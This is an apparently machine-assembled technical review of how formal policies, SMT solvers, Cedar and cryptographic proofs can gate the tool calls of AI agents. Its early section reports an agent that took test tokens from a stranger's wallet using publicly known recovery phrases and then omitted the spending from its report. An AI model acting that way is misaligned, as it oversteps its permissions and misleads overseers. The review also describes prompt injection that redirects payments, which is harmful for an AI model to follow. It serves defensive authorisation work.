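# Formal methods and cryptographic proofs for authorising the actions of AI agents

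## What has to be authorised, and what each kind of proof can show

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools such as a payment interface, a mailbox or a database. Authorisation means deciding whether a particular action may go ahead. In conventional software, a programmer fixes the sequence of steps in advance and can build checks into it. An agent chooses its steps as it runs, partly in response to text that strangers wrote, so its operator (the organisation that deploys it) needs something outside the model to check every action before it takes effect.

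Formal methods are techniques for stating a system's requirements in mathematical language and using logic to prove whether the system meets them. Cryptographic proofs let one party convince another that a computation produced a given result, without the other party rerunning it and, in some versions, without revealing the data. Researchers have begun to combine the two for AI agents. The operator writes rules in a language a machine can evaluate, a program checks the agent's actions against them, and a cryptographic proof lets outsiders verify the result of that check.

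The *policy* is the set of rules about which actions an agent may take. A *request* is one specific action the agent asks to perform, specified by the tool, the operation, its arguments and the resource it acts on. The *gate* is the program between the agent and its tools that allows or refuses each request.

### Why a valid credential does not settle a request

Authentication establishes who is making a request, but not whether they are authorised to make it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, separates authentication from authorisation because they fail differently. An agent can present a genuine token and still lack authority for its request. Proof of delegation can likewise leave it unclear whether a specific request is authorised. Under OAuth, the standard by which a user lets one program act for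 them at another service, permissions are expressed as short labels called scopes. The scope "email.send", for example, covers sending mail but does not specify the recipient, the content or the task the user had in mind.

In *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents*, Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández (2026) state that "request q is authorised" does not follow from either "agent A is authentic" or "user U delegated a capability to A". In their model, a request has seven fields: the agent's identifier, the action, the resource, the context, the policy version, a nonce (a single-use number that exposes repeated requests) and a time. Authentication verifies only the identifier, and most of the other values do not exist yet when the user gives the agent its credential.

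An incident at OpenAI on 26 June 2026 shows how much the two can differ. Grigera Naón (2026) reports in the Fortune article *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds* that an internal research model was asked to update a cryptocurrency trading app and get its code to run on Sepolia, a test version of the Ethereum blockchain. Transactions there require a fee in test tokens. The prompt gave the model neither a funded wallet nor permission to spend anything. When the model could not get free tokens from developer services, it wrote a script that checked 362 wallet addresses linked to publicly known recovery phrases (sequences of words that unlock a wallet), found one with enough tokens and used them to pay the fees. The model's final report omitted the spending, and OpenAI discovered it only on 25 September, in an audit of earlier runs.

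The tokens had little real value. The Free Press Journal's *An OpenAI Agent Stole Funds From A Crypto Wallet* adds that the model signed the transaction with the wallet's own private key. A signature check would have found nothing wrong, because it doesn't test whether the owner gave permission, and here the owner hadn't. According to the logs, the model also considered whether it might use the account, and concluded that this was acceptable because the phrase was public and the tokens were worthless. The model considered the right question but answered it wrongly, which is a fair argument for making the decision outside the model.

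### The confused deputy and prompt injection

An agent can also misuse authority that it legitimately holds. Norm Hardy described this problem in 1988 and called it the *confused deputy*. His deputy was a compiler with the right to write to a system directory, where it kept usage statistics. A user without that right told the compiler to write its debugging output to a file in that directory that held billing records, and the compiler overwrote them. For agents, *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) defines the problem as a case where the pair (agent, resource) is in the relation of permitted accesses but (user, resource) is not. For example, an employee who may not open the personnel database asks the agent for everyone's salary, and the agent, which may open it, provides the data. A gate that checks the employee's own rights prevents this.

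Prompt injection is harder to stop by comparing the user's rights with the agent's. In this attack, someone plants instructions in text that the model will read, such as an email, a web page or a support ticket, and the model follows them as if they came from its user. Suppose an email tells a purchasing agent to send this month's payment to a new account. Both the user and the agent are allowed to make payments, so comparing their rights does not reveal a problem. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) says: "The agent is authorized; the use is not intended." The gate therefore has to check the values inside the request, above all who gets the money.

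Common software for building agents lets developers limit which tools an agent can call, but by default it does not decide whether a call with particular values may run. Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, found this in the public code of all three projects audited: LangChain/LangGraph and LlamaIndex, two frameworks for building agents, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to the payment company Stripe. A type check does not fill the gap, because an attacker's account number also has a valid format. In a demonstration with a mock payment system, LangChain's normal dispatch executed a call that redirected a merchant's payouts to an attacker. A gate that held the operator's list of verified accounts refused the same call.

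A companion test measured how often 27 real models would emit such a call when planted instructions presented the dangerous action as part of the user's task. The 12 cheaper models attempted the unauthorised call at a mean rate of about 60 per cent, and the 15 flagship models at about 19 per cent. These were attempts in a sandbox, and the rates varied widely, with one model never attempting the call and others attempting it every time. Even so, they show that an operator cannot count on the model to decline. Mellafe Zuvic adds that the remedy requires the operator to write the list of accounts and keep it out of the model's reach, because otherwise an injection that can alter the payment could also alter the list.

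### The payment rule as a formal policy

A gate needs a *formal policy*, one that a machine can evaluate without interpretation. Mathematically, it is a predicate, a function that takes a request and facts about its circumstances and returns true or false. Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández require the predicate to be deterministic, so that the same inputs always give the same answer.

The running example from here on is the *payment rule* of a purchasing agent. The agent may pay a listed supplier if the day's total stays within 1,500 euros and the payment is at most 500 euros or has a manager's approval. Let L be the list of suppliers, s the supplier, t the sum already spent today, a the amount of the payment, and m a value that is true when a manager has approved it. Then:

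Permit(s, t, a, m) = (s ∈ L) ∧ (t + a ≤ 1500) ∧ (a ≤ 500 ∨ m)

The sign ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or", and s ∈ L means that s is on the list. If the agent has spent 1,200 euros today, a payment of 250 to a listed supplier passes, because the total is 1,450. A payment of 400 fails, and a manager's approval doesn't change that, because m occurs only in the last bracket. The English sentence could also mean that approval lifts both limits. The brackets rule out that reading, but only the company can say whether it was the one it wanted.

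The formula takes t and m as given. If the agent reported its own spending, it could evade the limit by lying, so the gate has to get t from the ledger and m from the approval system. The *specification* is the formal policy together with definitions like these and the tool models it relies on.

### What an SMT solver can answer

One payment can be tested against the rule by inserting its values and computing the result. Checking all possible payments requires another method, because there are too many to try one by one. An *SMT solver* (short for "satisfiability modulo theories") is a program that checks whether some choice of values makes a logical formula over numbers, strings and other data true. "Modulo theories" means that the solver handles symbols such as + and ≤ with their arithmetical meaning. The solver returns "satisfiable", "unsatisfiable" or "unknown".

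*Satisfiable* means that some values make the formula true, and the solver returns an example. The payment rule can permit more than 500 euros at once if Permit(s, t, a, m) ∧ a > 500 is satisfiable. The solver might return a listed supplier with t = 0, a = 800 and m = true.

A formula is *unsatisfiable* if no values make it true. A solver can prove a general claim by searching for a violation and finding that none exists. To check that the rule never permits more than 500 euros without a manager, we give the solver the query Permit(s, t, a, m) ∧ a > 500 ∧ ¬m, where ¬ means "not". The last bracket of the rule contradicts the rest of the query, so the query is unsatisfiable and the claim holds for every supplier and amount. If the solver had found values that satisfied the query, they would be a *counterexample*, a concrete case in which the claim fails.

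*Unknown* means that the solver stopped without a result. It may have run out of time or memory, or the formula may belong to a class for which no general procedure exists, such as equations that multiply whole-number variables together. The payment rule only adds and compares, and complete procedures exist for such formulas. An "unknown" result is not evidence either way, so a gate that depends on the solver should refuse the request when it gets one.

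### Formal proofs and cryptographic proofs

An answer of "unsatisfiable" comes from a large, complicated program that may contain errors. A *formal proof* reduces what one has to trust, because each step follows a fixed logical rule and a small program can check it line by line. The proof of the claim above is short. If the rule permits the payment, then a ≤ 500 or m holds. If m is also false, then a ≤ 500, which contradicts a > 500. Anyone relying on the result needs to trust the checker, but not whoever or whatever found the proof. In proof-carrying code, a technique from the 1990s, the supplier of a program provides a proof of this kind. However, the checker must be given everything, including the policy.

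A cryptographic proof is a string of data that a *prover* computes from particular inputs and a *verifier* checks with a calculation. Unlike a formal proof, it contains no steps of reasoning that anyone could read. It concerns a public *statement* and a *witness*, which is the private data that make the statement true.

Suppose a bank will execute the purchasing agent's payments only with evidence that they obey the payment rule, but the company does not want to show the bank its supplier list or its spending. The statement could then contain the supplier, the amount, an identifier of the policy, and *commitments* to the list and the day's total. A commitment is a short value that fixes hidden data so that nobody can change them later. The witness would be the list, the total and, where necessary, a manager's signed approval. The proof shows that the hidden data match the commitments, that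 any approval carries a valid signature, and that the payment obeys the rule.

Three properties matter for such a proof:

- *Soundness*: a prover without a valid witness cannot get the verifier to accept, except with negligible probability. Here the prover must show that it *knows* a witness. For many commitments, data that fit the value and satisfy the rule will exist somewhere in the mathematical sense, even if no one could ever find them, so a proof of mere existence would be nearly empty.
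- *Succinctness*: the proof is short, and verifying it costs much less than redoing the work. For the payment rule alone this is worth nothing, since a few comparisons are quicker than any cryptographic verification. It pays when the check runs over a long ledger or a plan with many steps. A proof with this property is a *succinct proof*.
- *Zero knowledge*: the verifier learns nothing beyond the truth of the statement. More exactly, an algorithm without the witness could produce transcripts that the verifier cannot tell from real ones, so the real ones cannot be leaking the witness. The statement itself remains visible. From a valid proof for a payment of 800 euros the bank can infer that a manager approved it.

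A proof can be succinct without being zero-knowledge, and the reverse.

Gabbay (2026), in *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI*, contrasts these proofs with signatures. A signature certifies origin by showing that the sender knew a certain key. His proposed certificate shows that an action satisfies a formal policy, without requiring the recipient to trust the agent or repeat the computation. The transaction on Sepolia had a signature but no such certificate.

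The formal proof above covers every payment the rule could permit, while the bank's proof covers only one. No amount of computing power can make an invalid derivation valid. The soundness of the bank's proof is probabilistic and usually rests on the assumption that certain mathematical problems are too hard for an attacker to solve, so an attacker with enough computing power could forge the proof. Unlike an ordinary formal proof, the bank's proof can be short and can hide its inputs. A formal proof can also serve as the witness of a cryptographic one, which lets the verifier learn that a derivation exists without reading it.

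Both kinds of proof depend on their premises being right. Gabbay notes that a valid certificate does not show that the specification is the right one. The bank's proof does not show that the committed total is what the company really spent today, so someone with access to the ledger has to vouch for that number. Evidence that a request satisfies the policy also does not show what the agent then executed, and Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández treat this gap as an open problem.

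### Who needs which

Cryptographic proofs take time to compute and add software that can contain errors. An operator that guards its own tools has no reason to use them, because it wrote the policy, runs the gate and can read its own logs. A proof is useful when an outsider has to rely on the decision but trusts neither the agent nor the operator, or when the policy must stay secret from the people who check compliance with it. An outsider who is allowed to see the policy and has authentic data can evaluate the rule again instead, if doing so takes little computation.

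| Who relies on the decision | Situation | What is needed |
|---|---|---|
| Operator guarding its own tools | Sees the policy and the data, and trusts its own gate | A gate that evaluates a formal policy |
| Operator about to put a policy into use | Wants to know what the policy permits across all requests | An SMT solver |
| Operator receiving programs or plans from an untrusted agent | May see everything, but does not want to trust whoever claims that the plan is safe | A formal proof and a small checker |
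| Third party that trusts neither agent nor operator | May see the policy and authentic data; the check is cheap | Its own evaluation of the policy |
| Third party that trusts neither agent nor operator | The check is too long to repeat | A succinct proof |
| Third party that trusts neither agent nor operator | The policy or the data must stay secret | A zero-knowledge proof, with commitments to the hidden parts |

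## Writing the policy in a formal language

A programmer can write the formula for the payment rule by hand, but most companies keep their rules in handbooks and terms of service, some of them hundreds of pages long. To build a gate from such a document, an operator has to choose a language the gate can evaluate and translate the document into it. Language models now do much of this translation, known as *autoformalisation*, and several groups have measured how often they get it wrong.

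### What each language can express

The more a language lets its authors express, the fewer questions a program can answer automatically about everything a policy permits. Cedar, an open-source authorisation language from Amazon Web Services (AWS), gives up a good deal of expressiveness for the sake of analysis. Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues (2024), in *Cedar*, explain that they left out side effects and general loops, so every decision terminates and the order of the rules makes no difference. In Cedar, the payment rule looks like this:

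```
permit (
  principal == Agent::"purchasing",
  action == Action::"pay",
  resource in SupplierList::"listed"
)
when {
  context.spentToday + context.amount <= 150000 &&
  (context.amount <= 50000 || context.managerApproved)
};
```

The part in round brackets fixes the agent, the action and the list of suppliers. The rest is the earlier formula, with t written as spentToday, a as amount and m as managerApproved. The gate supplies these values in a record called the context. Amounts are in cents because Cedar's arithmetic works on whole numbers. A finance manager who has never seen Cedar could probably follow the rule, which helps when that manager has to approve it.

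Cedar denies by default, so it rejects any payment that no permit rule covers. A forbid rule overrides every permit rule, which lets a company block a supplier under investigation without editing the payment rule. As *How We Built Cedar* (2024) explains, Cedar ignores any rule that raises an error when evaluated. This is safe for a permit rule, because the payment loses its permission. But if the company had written the daily limit as a forbid rule alongside a broad permit rule, a sum exceeding the largest number Cedar can store would make the forbid rule raise an error. Cedar would then ignore that rule and allow the payment. Cedar's validator checks policies against a *schema*, which declares the types of agents, resources and actions. It catches most errors in advance, but not this kind of overflow.

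Cutler and colleagues, most of whom worked at AWS, found Cedar about 29 to 35 times faster than OpenFGA and 43 to 81 times faster than Rego, two other open-source authorisation languages. These differences hardly matter for an agent whose model takes seconds over each step. A better reason to choose Cedar is that its policies can be analysed automatically. A program can translate any validated Cedar policy into a formula for an SMT solver, and the formulas belong to a decidable class, so the solver always reaches a yes-or-no answer with enough time. In the tests, translating and solving took 75 milliseconds on average.

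Cedar evaluates each request separately and keeps no record of earlier ones. To enforce a rule such as "pay only after checking the invoice", the gate therefore has to record the check and pass it to Cedar as another context value, as it does with the day's total. Part of the rule is then in the gate's code, which Cedar's analysis doesn't cover.

Google's Common Expression Language (CEL) is a lighter option, which Kubernetes uses to decide which changes to a computing cluster to accept. CEL expressions always terminate, and the payment rule's condition looks almost the same in CEL. However, CEL has no permit and forbid rules, so the surrounding program must define how to combine several expressions and how to treat errors. To find out what a CEL policy permits across all requests, an operator must also translate it for a solver first.

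SMT-LIB is the standard input language of SMT solvers. It puts each operator before its arguments, so the payment rule becomes `(and (listed s) (<= (+ t a) 1500) (or (<= a 500) m))`. Authors can declare any quantities they like, including separate ones for each step of a run, so they can write rules about order. *MANTRA* (2026), a system that generates compliance tests for agents, encodes a rule that a warehouse picker may be assigned only after an inventory check. It creates a copy of the variables for each step up to a fixed number h and constrains the order of the two calls, so the result covers only runs of at most h steps. SMT-LIB also lets authors write formulas that the solver cannot settle, and few managers will read prefix notation with confidence.

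Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, and Lean, a language for writing and checking mathematical proofs, can express rules about runs of any length. *Soteria* (2026) uses Dafny to check that every possible run of an agent's plan satisfies the policy. But automatic proof can fail, and then someone has to supply the missing steps. In *interwhen* (2026), a language model writes a Lean specification from the policy's rules, then a program that checks compliance, and then a proof that the program matches the specification. The proof rules out mistakes in the program, but the model may have misread the original rules when it wrote the specification.

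### How a language model translates a policy

The most fully documented translation pipeline is in Automated Reasoning checks (ARc), a commercial AWS service that checks chatbot answers against a company's policy. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (Bayless, Buliani and colleagues, 2025) first described it, and a later version of the paper (An, Bayless and colleagues) gives newer figures.

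ARc splits the document into passages. For each passage, a language model declares variables, gives each a type and describes it in plain English. For example, the true-or-false variable "isLowSeason" records whether a park visit falls in the low season. The model then writes rules over these variables in SMT-LIB, and a program returns any malformed rules for repair. Next, ARc combines the passages, merging variables whose descriptions have similar meanings. A 274-page document produced 1,968 variables and 1,467 rules.

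The choice of variables deserves the closest review, because every later check uses them. *AutoCedar* (Vatsa, Shome and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a system that writes Cedar policies, gives the example of a musician who lets band members download her new album. If the schema records only that a user has the role "band member", members of any band can download it. If the schema links each album to a band and each band to its members, only members of that album's band can. Both versions are valid Cedar, and no later check can detect the error in the role version. The payment rule has the same weakness, because its variable managerApproved doesn't record which payment the manager approved. If the approval system sets it to true for any approval on file, last week's approval of another payment will count as approval for today's.

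Exceptions are another common source of error. One airline's refund policy first denies refunds to passengers who did not travel although the flight operated. It later grants refunds in special cases, such as when the airline denied the passenger boarding. ARc's first translation made both into rules without exceptions, so they contradicted each other for a passenger who was denied boarding. The solver exposed the contradiction, and a person could then repair the rules. The policy also offers a possible refund after a five-hour delay, but it is unclear whether a passenger who took the delayed flight qualifies, and only the airline can settle that question.

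Besides searching for contradictions, a system can look for errors by having a second model compare the rules with the original text. Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, translate the formal version back into English, formalise that English again and test whether the two formal versions are equivalent. This method needs no correct answer to compare against, but it will miss a misreading that survives translation in both directions. ARc uses fixed templates to display its rules to human reviewers as "if … then …" sentences, so that no language model can distort them. AutoCedar shows a reviewer one short condition at a time to approve, next to the sentence it came from.

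### ARc's second translation and its error rate

ARc translates the policy once, before use, and then translates each answer it checks. For example, a model translates "Since you have at least $50, you can enter the park" into a premise P (the visitor has at least $50) and a conclusion C (entry is allowed). The answer is "Valid" if the formal policy M and P together entail C, written M ∧ P ⊨ C. If they do not, the solver can return a counterexample.

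A payment request usually does not need to be translated into the formal language, because its amount is already a number in a labelled field. Translation is needed when a rule depends on free text, for instance when the gate must check whether an email counts as a manager's approval. A mistake in translating the policy gives the same wrong result for every request it affects, but a reviewer may catch it before the policy is used. Requests are translated after that review, so a mistake can happen at any time, and a stranger who writes part of the text can try to cause one.

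To reduce run-time errors, ARc has three models translate each answer. It scores a translation "if P then C" by the share of the three translations that imply it without contradicting P, and by default it withholds approval unless all three do. An and colleagues tested this on 563 questions and answers about public documents, using translated policies that nobody had reviewed. They checked each answer three times, for 1,689 decisions. ARc approved a correct answer in 169 decisions and a wrong one in 10, and it withheld approval from a correct answer in 962.

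The paper reports these results as 99.4 per cent *soundness*, meaning the share of all decisions that were not wrong approvals. This differs from the soundness of a cryptographic proof. A system that never approves anything would score 100 per cent. An and colleagues acknowledge this and also report recall, the share of correct answers approved, which is 14.9 per cent. Of the 179 approvals, 10 (5.6 per cent) were wrong, a figure that may matter more to a user who sees an approval.

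In the same test, a panel of three language-model judges that had to agree approved 366 correct answers and 30 wrong ones. ARc approved a third as many wrong answers, but also fewer than half as many correct ones. Unlike the judges, ARc returns a formal translation of the answer and, for many verdicts, the rules that produced the verdict, so a person can inspect them. Each ARc check takes 5 to 15 seconds on average.

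With the policies unchanged and a single model translating each answer, ARc approved 317 correct answers and 27 wrong ones. Requiring three models to agree removed 17 of the wrong approvals and 148 of the correct ones. After people spent several hours revising the airline's refund rules, correct approvals rose from 11 to 20 out of 44, and wrong approvals fell from two to none. Those tests contained only 18 statements that ARc should have rejected, so a true error rate as high as 15 per cent could still have produced no errors. The revisers had also seen about two thirds of the tests while they worked.

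When an answer is withheld, a chatbot can use the reasons ARc returns to revise it and try again. On policies from six businesses, three rounds of revision raised the share of approved answers from 9 to 46 per cent, though ARc itself assessed the revised answers.

### Cedar policies from an agent's instructions

*Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (Mondl, Maisel and Brock, 2026), a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, applies the approach to tool calls. The pipeline starts from an agent's instructions, its policy documents and its tool descriptions in the format of MCP, a common standard for connecting models to tools. A program derives the Cedar schema from the tool descriptions, so no language model has to invent the names of actions and arguments. Gemini 3 Pro then writes the rules. Cedar's tools reject rules with syntax errors, mismatched types or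 contradictions, and rules that can never have an effect. A smaller model compares the remaining rules with the text and sends back criticism. The paper calls the resulting policies "formally verified", but the formal checks cover only the form and consistency of the rules, while the smaller model judges whether they match the text.

Mondl and colleagues tested the pipeline on MedAgentBench, in which agents work with electronic patient records. The benchmark has no safety policy, so an earlier group had written one with 88 rules and programmed 23 of them by hand. Mondl and colleagues fed all 88 to their pipeline and also had a language model copy further constraints from the earlier group's code. They then replayed recorded agent runs through the Cedar policy. With the 23 hand-written rules already in force, it still blocked 167 of 300 runs on ordinary tasks and 42 of 49 runs with prompts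 designed to provoke a violation.

By these numbers, the Cedar policy is stricter than the hand-written rules, but we don't know whether it is correct, because nobody determined which calls the 88 rules forbid. Across three versions of the tools, 259 runs on ordinary tasks tried to change a patient record, and Cedar blocked 253 of them. A policy that banned every change would have scored slightly better. The rules that fired most often require the agent to restate the patient's identity and to obtain confirmation before it writes. If the recorded agents had never been told to do either, the blocks may well be faithful to the policy, but only a live test could show whether an agent can still finish its work under it.

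The paper's tables contradict its statement that a run without an attempted change cannot be blocked. In one version of the tools, Cedar blocked 173 runs on ordinary tasks, but only 79 of them included an attempted change. Some rules evidently also stop agents from reading records.

The tool calls are already structured, so the pipeline needs no second language-model translation when the agent runs. Its results therefore reflect only the policy translation. They measure how much the translated policy blocks, but not how often the translation is wrong.

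### NOMOS and rules that cannot work

*NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) gives the language model much less freedom. People first write a list of conditions that the gate can evaluate, such as "the user has confirmed" or "the ticket is basic economy", with 34 conditions covering three customer-service domains. The model then reads the policy clause by clause and may only select a condition from the list and the tools that condition should govern. NOMOS turns each selection into either a prohibition, which blocks a tool while the condition holds, or a precondition, which blocks a tool until the condition holds. The model reads the policy five times, and NOMOS keeps only the rules that appear in a majority of the readings.

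Before the vote, a *static pass* examines each candidate rule without running it. It uses only the tool descriptions and two tables that list which arguments each condition reads and which tools can satisfy it, with no solver or language model. Yu and colleagues found that the model had turned "authenticate the user at the beginning of the conversation" into a rule that blocked every tool until authentication, including the two tools that perform it, so no conversation could have got past the rule. The static pass removed those two tools from the rule's scope. Other candidates required the user's approval to look up a flight, or depended on an argument that the tool doesn't have.

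For the airline policy, the pass repaired or rejected 29 of 79 candidates (37 per cent), and ten rules remained after the vote and the removal of duplicates. For the retail policy, it repaired or rejected 7 of 53, and five rules remained. When Yu and colleagues switched off all the checks, including the vote, in a separate experiment, they got 14 rules for the airline policy, eight of which could not function, and five for the retail policy, three of which could not function. A more capable model made some of the same mistakes.

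The static pass cannot detect a working rule that misstates the policy. A telecom policy told agents to check that a bill was overdue before requesting payment. The model instead wrote a rule that prohibited payment requests while a bill was overdue. Yu and colleagues caught the error by replaying old conversations. The rule would have refused 47 of the 49 payment requests in runs that had ended successfully.

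They then tested the finished rules on τ²-bench, which simulates customers who ask an agent to change bookings or orders under a written policy. On its 50 airline tasks, with five attempts at each, an agent without the gate made 353 changes to the database, of which 234 (66.3 per cent) broke the policy. With the gate, three of 116 changes (2.6 per cent) broke it. The share of successful attempts rose from 39.2 to 47.6 per cent, a difference that could be chance. The share of tasks solved on every one of two, three or four attempts rose by 13 or 14 points, which is less likely to be chance. On the retail tasks, violations fell from 30.8 to 6.9 per cent of changes, and task success did not change significantly.

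Yu and colleagues counted violations using a separate set of 16 hand-written airline rules, so the gate was not checked against its own rules. The count still depends on how the policy is interpreted. The airline policy requires a "yes" from the customer before any change. If one "yes" counts for several announced changes, the violation rate without the gate falls from 66.3 to 36.8 per cent, while the rate with it stays at 2.6 per cent. The policy also forbids changes to basic economy flights but allows customers to upgrade the cabin. The compiled rule blocked such upgrades, and the hand-written rule contained the same mistake, so comparing them could not reveal it. NOMOS also extracted rules from only six of the policy's eight sections, and the gate does not enforce clauses that the model missed.

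NOMOS calls no language model at run time and makes each decision in microseconds, but it interprets what users write crudely. In a test on travel tasks, it looked for verbs such as "update" or "pay" to decide whether the user had asked for a change, so it refused a legitimate request to "add an event". In a test on the messaging service Slack, its rules allowed only targets that the user had named. They stopped every attack but cut the share of ordinary tasks completed from 90.5 to 14.3 per cent, because much of the work involved replying to people or opening links that the agent had found in messages. The company behind NOMOS has published the rules but not the compiler or the gate, so others cannot repeat the translation.

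### Accuracy against a known correct policy

AutoCedar provides the cleanest measurement of the policy translation, because Vatsa and colleagues built 200 test cases for which they already had a correct Cedar policy. They gave AutoCedar the correct schema and used a solver to check whether its policy permitted exactly the same requests as the correct one. It did in 178 cases (89 per cent). The same language model succeeded in 132 cases (66 per cent) when asked to write the policy directly.

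AutoCedar first writes a plan that lists requests the policy must permit and limits it must not exceed, then accepts a policy only if a solver confirms that it satisfies the plan. In the 197 cases it completed, every policy passed this check, but 19 were still wrong because their plans were wrong. In 17 of these, the plan required the policy to permit requests that the correct policy denies, which is the more dangerous kind of error for an authorisation check.

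The gap was much wider when the systems had to create their own schema from the requirements of a medical records application. AutoCedar's schema could express 181 of 208 test requests, and its policy decided 179 of those correctly. The schema from the model working alone could express 189, but its policy decided only 51 correctly, largely because the schema's broad actions and generic resources blurred distinctions the rules depended on.

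Vatsa and colleagues have not yet tested AutoCedar with people approving the plans. A language model wrote the English requirements for the 200 cases from structured specifications, which makes them more explicit than a typical company handbook. Accuracy on real documents is probably lower as a result.

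## Testing the policy before it is used

The test cases for AutoCedar came with a correct policy for comparison, but a company translating its own handbook has no such reference. It can instead use a solver to check properties of the policy across every possible request, and it can compare the policy with separate evidence of what its authors meant. The solver's results are definite, but they cover only the properties that someone thought to state.

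### Questions a solver can settle for every request

Consider a policy with permit rules p1, p2, … and forbid rules f1, f2, …, each a formula over the values in a request. As in Cedar, a request passes if at least one permit rule covers it and no forbid rule does:

Permit = (p1 ∨ p2 ∨ …) ∧ ¬(f1 ∨ f2 ∨ …)

The operator turns a question into a satisfiability query by writing a formula that is true of exactly the requests that would settle it. The solver then searches for such a request.

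| Question | Query | If the solver finds a request | If no request exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can this permit rule ever apply? | p1 | The rule covers that request | The rule is dead |
| Does the rule let through every call to a tool? | (call to the tool) ∧ ¬p1 | The rule leaves that call out | The rule sets no condition on the tool |
| Do the forbid rules cancel it? | p1 ∧ ¬(f1 ∨ f2 ∨ …) | That request still passes | The permit rule has no effect |
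| Do other permit rules make it redundant? | p1 ∧ ¬(p2 ∨ p3 ∨ …) | Only this rule covers that request | The rule adds nothing |
| Does the policy permit anything in a forbidden class B? | Permit ∧ B | It is a counterexample | The policy never permits B |
| Does the new version permit more than the old one? | New ∧ ¬Old | Only the new version permits it | The new version adds no permissions |

In the first four rows, a search that finds nothing points to a likely mistake, while in the last two, a search that finds something does. The first four searches also require no knowledge of what the company wants, so a service can run them on any policy it receives.

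AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows*, a post about the company's gate for agents, gives an example of each of the first three. One rule permits refunds only if the customer's tier is both "Gold" and "Platinum", so it can never apply; its author had typed "and" instead of "or". Another permits a bulk discount if the order is for at least 100 items or for fewer than 100, a condition every order meets. In the third example, one rule permits refunds below $100 for gold customers, but another forbids refunds below $500 for gold and platinum customers. Each rule looks reasonable alone, but together they refuse every gold customer a refund.

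In a policy without overrides, such as the rules that ARc writes in SMT-LIB, the rules contradict each other for a case when they cannot all be true together with the facts of that case. The solver checks for this, which is how it found the conflict over airline passengers who were denied boarding.

Comparing two versions of a policy takes two queries. New ∧ ¬Old looks for requests that only the new version permits, and Old ∧ ¬New looks for requests that only the old version permits. If neither query has a solution, the versions are equivalent. If only the first has one, the new version is strictly more permissive, and if only the second has one, it is strictly less permissive. If both have solutions, each version permits something that the other refuses. In AWS's example, an edit changes a discount rule that excluded limited-edition products so that it excludes them only when the order exceeds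 200 items. The added condition narrows the exclusion and so makes the rule more permissive, though a reader may assume that adding a condition makes it stricter. An order for 73 limited-edition items, for example, now gets the discount.

If the comparison finds that the new policy is more permissive, a person still has to decide whether the change was intended, since the company may have wanted to relax the rule.

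According to AWS's *Policy create and update*, operators of the AgentCore gate can choose between two modes for checking a new policy. The strict mode checks the policy together with all those already in force, and rejects it if it finds rules that are too permissive, too restrictive or without effect. The other mode checks only that the policy fits the schema, so it would accept all three refund and discount examples.

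### Two errors in the payment rule

Suppose someone writes the payment rule without its brackets:

s ∈ L ∧ t + a ≤ 1500 ∧ a ≤ 500 ∨ m

By convention ∧ binds more tightly than ∨, much as multiplication binds more tightly than addition, so the formula means (s ∈ L ∧ t + a ≤ 1500 ∧ a ≤ 500) ∨ m. A manager's approval now permits a payment by itself. To test the daily limit, the operator gives the solver the query

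Permit(s, t, a, m) ∧ t + a > 1500

This is unsatisfiable for the correct rule. For the faulty rule, the solver can return t = 1,400, a = 400 and m = true, a permitted payment that brings the day's total to 1,800 euros.

The earlier query, which checks whether the rule ever permits more than 500 euros without a manager, does not detect this error. When m is false, the faulty formula still requires a ≤ 500, so the solver correctly finds no violation. An operator who ran only that query would have a valid proof, but the rule would still have no working daily limit.

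The damage from this mistake also depends on the policy language. In the bare formula, approval lets the agent pay a supplier who isn't on the list. The Cedar version puts the list in round brackets, outside the condition, so the same mistake would let the agent exceed the daily limit but not pay an unlisted supplier.

The other error is in the rule exactly as it has stood so far. Nobody has said that a payment must be positive. The query is

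Permit(s, t, a, m) ∧ a ≤ 0

and the solver can return a listed supplier with t = 1,450, a = −100 and m = false. The amount is below 500 and the new total, 1,350, is below 1,500, so the rule permits the request and the day's total falls. What happens to the money depends on the payment interface, which may well reject a negative amount. But if the gate has already entered the request in the ledger, the agent has 100 euros more to spend than it should. A single request for −1,500 would free the whole day's allowance.

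The repair adds that a is at least 1:

Permit(s, t, a, m) = (s ∈ L) ∧ (a ≥ 1) ∧ (t + a ≤ 1500) ∧ (a ≤ 500 ∨ m)

This condition sets a minimum payment of one euro when amounts are in whole euros, and one cent in the Cedar version, which counts in cents. The query a ≤ 0 now has no solution.

It is easy to leave out a lower bound. AWS publishes a sample policy for a refund agent that permits any refund below 500, even a negative one. The refund tool may reject negative amounts itself, which would prevent any harm. But the checks for dead, unconditional and cancelled rules wouldn't flag this rule, because it covers some requests and not others, as a correct rule does. Somebody has to check how the policy handles amounts of zero or less to find the gap.

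Some counterexamples describe situations that cannot occur. For example, when the operator checks whether the repaired rule can permit a single payment above 1,500 euros, the solver may return t = −1,000, a = 2,000 and m = true. If the ledger's total never falls below zero, the operator can add t ≥ 0 to the query to rule out this counterexample. The result then holds only under that assumption, which fails if a bookkeeper enters a supplier's refund as negative spending and the total falls below zero. The operator also needs to check that the assumptions don't contradict each other. If they do, no request can satisfy them all, so every query comes back unsatisfiable and every claim appears proved.

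### From Zelkova to policies for agents

Researchers used solvers to check access policies long before there were AI agents to control. Zelkova, a tool that AWS built to analyse the policies governing its customers' cloud resources, brought the method into daily use. Backes, Bolignano and colleagues described it in 2018 in *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT*. Until then, some customers had searched their policies for suspicious patterns such as wildcards, which ignores how statements interact. Others had tried to list all possible requests, but there were far too many.

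Zelkova's core operation is deciding whether policy X is at most as permissive as policy Y. This holds if Y allows every request that X allows, which means that X ∧ ¬Y is unsatisfiable. In the paper's example, policy X lets students read an exam and lets teaching assistants read the exam and its answers. Policy Y lets everyone read everything in the course folder, except that students may not read the answers. Y therefore allows everything that X does, but the converse fails because Y also lets anyone who is neither a student nor an assistant read the answers, including strangers on the internet.

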